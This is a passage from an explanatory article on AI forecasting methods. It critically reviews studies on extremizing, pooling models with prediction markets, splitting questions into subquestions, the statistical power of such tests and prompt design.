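Extremizing helped more than averaging did. Alur and colleagues raised the odds to the power 1.73, which turns 80% into 92%. They took this value from Neyman and Roughgarden's guarantee for large groups and chose it in advance rather than fitting it to these questions. In theory, extremizing works because forecasters have separate evidence, which is only partly true of copies of one model. Alur and colleagues instead attribute the benefit to the models' tendency to hedge, for example by giving 60% when 85% would be right. The system still scored slightly better than the superforecasters after their median was extremized too, but its advantage could have been due to chance even before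 that adjustment (p = 0.15).

Search engines can also compromise tests on past events by returning articles that reveal the outcome. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results did so. When they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question that had at least five suspicious results, the score worsened only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. They also tried another model but rejected its excellent score because leaks affected 57% of the questions.

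An organiser who pools different bots also has to consider their skill. Metaculus ranked the bots on one set of questions and then compared teams of different sizes with the Pros on another. The top bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, though the decline levelled off at about 50 bots. Differences among the small teams were too noisy to show which size was best, but adding dozens of weaker bots clearly didn't help.

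### Can a model improve on the average?

A model can also read several forecasts, with the reasoning behind them, and decide on a final answer. This resembles a group discussion, and raises the same question of whether the result is better than a simple average. Alur and colleagues tested three versions:

| How the system combines ten forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| A model picks the best one | 0.1191 |
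| A model reads them and writes a new forecast | 0.1168 |
| Simple average | 0.1140 |
| A model looks for disagreements and searches for evidence to settle them | 0.1125 |

Models that only read the forecasts fell short, and the researchers found that their reasoning gave too much weight to unusual opinions. The last version did better because it could look up a base rate or check a disputed fact. The system also replaced the average forecast only when the model reported high confidence in its correction.

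The advantage over the average is 0.0015, less than a quarter of the gain from extremizing. Chance can easily produce differences of this size. Alur and colleagues twice picked single runs at random as a baseline, and the two scores were 0.1182 and 0.1199. The two methods also didn't involve equal effort, because the reconciling model did extra research that the average didn't include. An organiser could have used those searches for an eleventh or twelfth forecast, although more forecasts would have added very little by then.

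The improvement may also disappear after extremizing. Alur and colleagues report a score of 0.1076 both for the extremized average and for their complete system, which includes the reconciling model. Unless both figures describe the same version of the system, reconciliation did not measurably improve the final score.

Cassi's system on ForecastBench also uses one model to analyse the reasoning of several others. Its forecasts are excellent, but it also generates subquestions, searches for recent information and combines different models. The institute does not report scores for the system with individual parts removed, so it is unclear how much the analysis step contributes.

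### Combining models with people

If people and models make different mistakes, pooling their forecasts could be more accurate than using either alone. Alur and colleagues tested this on 1,610 questions from a prediction market, where the price pools the opinions of many traders. The price alone scored 0.111 and their system alone scored 0.126. An average of the two that gave the system a third of the weight scored 0.106.

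A less accurate forecaster can improve the pool if it disagrees with the better one often enough. When the model has weight w and the market has weight 1 − w, the pooled Brier score is

w × model's score + (1 − w) × market's score − w(1 − w) × average squared difference between the two forecasts

Without the last term, the pool would have scored about 0.116. The actual score implies that the model and the market typically differed by about 21 percentage points. This is consistent with the researchers' test on 1,750 live markets, where the system's forecasts typically differed from the price by 23 points. The same formula suggests that a simple average of the model's and the market's forecasts would have scored about 0.107, so most of the benefit didn't depend on finding the right weights.

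The results are less certain than they would be with 1,610 separate events, because Alur and colleagues took 322 markets and asked about each at five different dates. All five versions of a question have the same outcome. When the researchers left out one question to test weights fitted on the others, its other four versions could remain in the data used for fitting. This probably didn't inflate the pool's measured performance much, since there was only one weight to estimate.

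On 76 ForecastBench questions from prediction markets, the pool scored 0.079, worse than the system's 0.075 alone. This may be because the system's forecast already used the market price. A version that searched the web scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with the price in its instructions. If Alur and colleagues used the version with the price in the pool, they counted the price twice. Giving a model the crowd's forecast is also a way of combining it with the model's, and here the result was better than the market's score of 0.096.

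Pools of people and models will become less useful if people start copying the models. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the answers that models later gave, but mostly because both moved towards the truth. After Spiro allowed for that, a 10-point gap between the models and the community was associated with a shift of about 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It also compared forecasts from before the launch with those from a few months afterwards, so it can't show how much forecasters rely on models now.

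### A test of splitting on 500 questions

FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research systems, tested splitting on real forecasts (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*). The researchers used models to write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, such as whether US regulators would approve a particular eye drug by the end of the year, and then randomly sampled 500 of them.

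For a direct forecast, GPT-5 researched the question on the web, and Gemini 3 Pro read the research and gave a probability. For a split forecast, a model first wrote three to five subquestions whose answers would help answer the main one. GPT-5 researched and forecast each of these, and Gemini 3 Pro read this material along with the original research before giving a probability. Because Gemini didn't have to multiply the probabilities of successive steps, this method is less vulnerable to the problems of long chains, but the test can't show whether such chains work.

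The Brier score was 0.141 for direct forecasts and 0.132 for split ones. The researchers checked how much this difference could depend on the choice of questions by repeatedly drawing new samples from their 500 questions, a method called bootstrapping. Split forecasts scored better in 94.4% of these samples. The abstract calls the improvement significant, but 94.4% corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.11, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

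Bosse and colleagues also separate each score into its parts:

| | Direct | Split | Effect of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration (lower is better) | 0.026 | 0.008 | improves the score by 0.018 |
| Discrimination (higher is better) | 0.091 | 0.083 | worsens the score by 0.008 |
| Brier score | 0.141 | 0.132 | improves the score by 0.009 |

The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding, but they show that splitting questions into subquestions improved calibration and slightly reduced discrimination. If the subquestions had revealed something new about particular events, discrimination should have improved.

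An organiser might have got the same gain by recalibrating the direct forecasts. On the full set of questions, the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the events happened. Lowering the probabilities would have corrected some of this overestimate. About a third of the possible improvement in calibration would have been enough to bring the direct score down to 0.132. Recalibrating with perfect hindsight, which is impossible in practice, would have lowered the direct score to 0.115 and the split score to 0.124, so the direct forecasts had more to gain from recalibration.

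The correction would have to suit the bias. When a model's forecasts are biased towards yes, extremizing moves those below 50% in the right direction but makes the bias worse above 50%. For example, raising the odds to the power 1.73 turns a forecast of 60% into 67%. A correction that lowers all the probabilities would fit these questions better. The organiser would also have to estimate the correction from earlier questions, as she would for a human crowd.

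Some of the improvement in calibration may have been luck. The same direct method had a miscalibration of 0.013 on all 1,499 questions, half the figure for the sample of 500. The direct forecasts were therefore unusually poorly calibrated in the sample, which left splitting more room to improve on them.

### The extra research

The split forecasts also drew on more research. Gemini 3 Pro read four to six research reports for each split forecast and one for each direct forecast. To separate the effect of splitting from that of extra research, the researchers could have run the direct research four to six times and either averaged the resulting forecasts or given Gemini all the reports. In Bridgewater's test, averaging ten runs improved the score by 0.0042, almost half of FutureSearch's gain from splitting. The systems and questions differed, but this suggests that repetition could explain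 a good part of the gain.

The researchers mostly investigated the main questions on 21 October and the subquestions on 23 October. Two extra days of news would rarely settle a question that was open until the end of December, but they could help with some. These differences didn't matter for the researchers' main purpose, which was to check whether additional effort helped on their questions.

Extra information doesn't always help a model. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models 150 questions, both with up to ten news extracts and without any. With the news, GPT-5's average Brier score across six subject areas improved from 0.23 to 0.21, while Claude 3.7's worsened from 0.24 to 0.25. These differences may be noise, since each area had only 25 questions, but the models' explanations show how news can mislead them.

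In one case, a model was asked whether applications to an academic programme called MATS would open in March. It answered correctly without news, but with news it confused the programme with the Mid-America Trucking Show and got the answer wrong. Subquestions could prevent such a mistake by making a model look up what the name means, or they could reinforce it by adding more reports about the wrong event. More research therefore doesn't automatically lead to a result like FutureSearch's, although that result can't show that splitting questions was responsible.

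### How large a test would have to be

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many questions a convincing test needs. The observed improvement was 0.009, and 94.4% of bootstrap samples also showed an improvement. This implies that the observed improvement was about 1.6 standard errors above zero, so one standard error was about 0.0057.

Researchers often plan a study to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a significant result if the effect is real. At the usual 5% level, this requires the true effect to be about 2.8 standard errors. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so the test would need

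500 × (2.8 / 1.59)² ≈ 1,550 questions

If splitting improves the score by 0.009, a test with 500 questions had only about a 36% chance of producing a significant result. FutureSearch had already written 1,499 questions, and a test on all of them would have been nearly large enough to detect that improvement reliably.

This estimate may be too low, because it assumes that the true improvement is as large as the observed one. If half of the gain came from luck, the test would need four times as many questions, or about 6,200. The effect would probably also be smaller in a comparison with recalibrated forecasts that used the same amount of research. But researchers could reduce the noise by averaging several runs of each method on every question.

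### Splitting within a single answer

Another kind of splitting, which takes less compute, is to have a model work through parts of a question before it gives a probability. In its standard prompt, Metaculus asks its own bots for the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. It gave all 65 bots the same prompt to compare the underlying models, so their results don't show whether the steps help.

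Studies that vary the prompt have found few reliable gains. In *Prompt engineering large language models' forecasting capabilities* (2025), Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues tried 38 prompts on several models and found that most made little difference. Mentioning base rates helped slightly. Asking for Bayesian reasoning, which splits a forecast into a starting probability and a series of updates, made the forecasts worse. Lu found that models did slightly better when they gave a range before a final probability. But o3's score worsened from 0.135 to 0.199 when Lu asked it to write a scene in which two famous forecasters discuss the outcome.

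Any benefit from such prompts may also fade as models improve. In research from February 2026, asking models to decompose factual questions improved accuracy less in the most advanced models, possibly because they already work through the parts without being told to. Factual questions aren't forecasts, but the result is a reason not to rely on older tests, such as niplav's small experiment with GPT-4.

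Splitting a question can also expose contradictions. Suppose a model gives the tram line an 80% chance of opening on time and a 50% chance of enough passengers if it does. When asked separately for the chance of both, it answers 55%, although its first two answers imply 40%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) measures such contradictions by how much a trader could gain by betting against the model's answers. It found that more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores.

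Consistency checks are useful because an organiser can run them immediately, without waiting years to count the tram's passengers. But they can't show whether 55% or 40% is closer to the truth.
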